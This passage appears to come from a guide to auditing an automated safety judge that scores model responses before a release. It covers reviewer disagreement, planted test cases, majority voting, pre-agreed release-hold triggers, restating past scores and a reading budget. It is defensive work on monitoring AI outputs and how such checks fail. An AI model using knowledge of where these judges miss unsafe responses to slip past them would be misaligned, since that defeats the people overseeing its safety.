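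### When reviewers are wrong

All these methods depend on the people who supply the true labels. Grossman and Cormack (2021) estimate in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that a legal expert who reviewed a whole collection would find about 65 percent of the documents that a second expert labeled relevant. A majority vote of three experts might find 75 percent.

Medical experts also disagree, and the second opinion is not necessarily right. *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening* describes a German study in which an independent expert reread 925 smears. The two readings agreed on 77.7 percent of them. Using the expert's readings to decide who needed further examination would have found five more cases but missed two that the first reading had caught.

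Individual reviewers can also drift from the standard. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports observations of barristers working on the Irish insurance case. At about the same stage of one review, one barrister marked 3 percent of a batch as relevant and another marked 97 percent, because the second had gradually adopted a much broader definition of relevance. To detect such drift, the organisers paired barristers and gave each 10 percent of the other's documents. Agreement ranged from 56 to 97 percent, depending on the category.

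Grossman and Cormack argue that if reviewers know or can guess a document's earlier label, the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. In an elusion test, reviewers know that every document comes from the discarded pile. Harbison and colleagues add that these reviewers usually have an incentive to find few relevant documents, so they apply a stricter standard of relevance than they did in the main review. Safety reviewers who receive a queue of unchanged items just before a release date are under the same pressure.

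*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit of missed cancers that hid the earlier result by mixing each suspect slide with two others. Three experienced pathologists read the set independently, and a result stood only if at least two agreed. A safety team can add planted cases to its shuffled queue, give each response from the random batch to two reviewers, and ask a third when they disagree.

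In the earlier audit example, false alarms by a single reviewer added about 18 unsafe responses to the estimated total. If three reviewers decided by majority vote and their errors were independent, false alarms would add less than one. Real reviewers share some misconceptions, so the improvement will be smaller. The planted cases also show how often the reviewers miss something.

### What a finding should trigger

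The team should agree on how to respond to the results before anyone sees them, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results as the release date approaches. The thresholds below are suggestions for the 2,000-prompt test.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm an unsafe response in the gravest class | Hold the release and read every pair in that category |
| The random batch contains at least two masked regressions | Widen the sample by another 200 pairs |
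| Reviewers disagree on more than a tenth of a category, or its policy changes | Clarify the policy and relabel the category |
| The judge catches too few planted cases, or several misses have the same cause | Repair the judge and rerun it on both versions' responses |
| The same fault affected earlier releases | Restate the earlier scores |
| The estimated unsafe rate is above the release limit | Hold the release |

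The threshold of two masked regressions is a compromise. A batch of 200 will include at least two about 85 percent of the time if the stratum contains 30 of them, but only about 9 percent of the time if it contains five. Acting on a single masked regression would raise these figures to 97 and 44 percent, so the team would often double its work over a small problem.

When the team widens the sample, it should add the new pairs to the old ones. The combined estimate will still tend to be slightly too low, because the team collects more data when the first estimate is too high by chance, but not when it is too low. The estimate from the first batch doesn't have this bias, so the team should report both estimates.

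US laboratories follow a rule that a safety team could adopt almost unchanged for restating scores. When a test fails on control samples, section 493.1282 requires the laboratory to evaluate all patient results from that run and from every run since the last acceptable one. Under the same rule, a team that found a fault in its judge would go back to the last release in which the judge passed its planted cases, rerun the repaired judge on all responses stored since then, and publish the corrected scores.

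Zhang and Yang propose numerical triggers for replacing a judge, based on about 200 calls to the new one. One trigger is to reject a judge that gives more than half of the items the same score. That would be a poor rule for safe-or-unsafe verdicts, since a good judge will call most responses from a safe model safe. Their other test for such a failure, whether the judge still separates known good items from known bad ones, does apply to these verdicts. They set the thresholds by convention after seeing some of their data, and recommend a larger check whenever a result is close to a threshold.

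### A budget for 2,000 prompts

The budget below covers one release of the example test, with 80 changed pairs, 80 pairs that the judge flagged twice and 1,840 pairs that it passed twice. One reading is one person reading one response. The team maintains 50 unsafe and 50 safe planted cases and replaces ten of each per release.

| Part | What reviewers read | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Changed items | All 80 pairs | 160 |
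| Random unchanged items, passed twice | 200 pairs, with two reviewers | 800 |
| Flagged items, unsafe verdict both times | 20 of 80 pairs | 40 |
| Prompts from earlier batches | 20 pairs | 40 |
| New planted cases | 20 responses, with two reviewers | 40 |
| Disagreements | About 20 third opinions | 20 |
| Total | | 1,100 |

At five minutes per reading, this takes about 92 hours, or eleven and a half working days for one person. Reviewing only the changed items would take 13 hours, and reading all 4,000 responses once would take 333 hours. Long agent runs would take far longer to read.

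Reviewers will see every regression that changed a verdict. If the judge misses as many unsafe responses as in the example, the random batch will almost certainly contain some of them. The team can estimate the number of unsafe new responses to within about 46, and the planted cases will reveal if the judge has stopped detecting obvious harm.

The audit budget is too small to reliably detect moderate hidden changes in one release. Masked regressions would have to outnumber masked fixes by about 80, or 4 percent of the whole test, for the audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Averaging several audits makes a steady decline easier to detect. If every release had a hidden net rise of 20 unsafe responses, averaging over seven releases would give the team about the same chance of detecting it, provided they chose in advance when to run the test.

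The random batch will usually miss a single serious failure, so the team should also read every response in its most serious categories at each release. For 60 prompts, this adds at most 120 readings, or ten hours.
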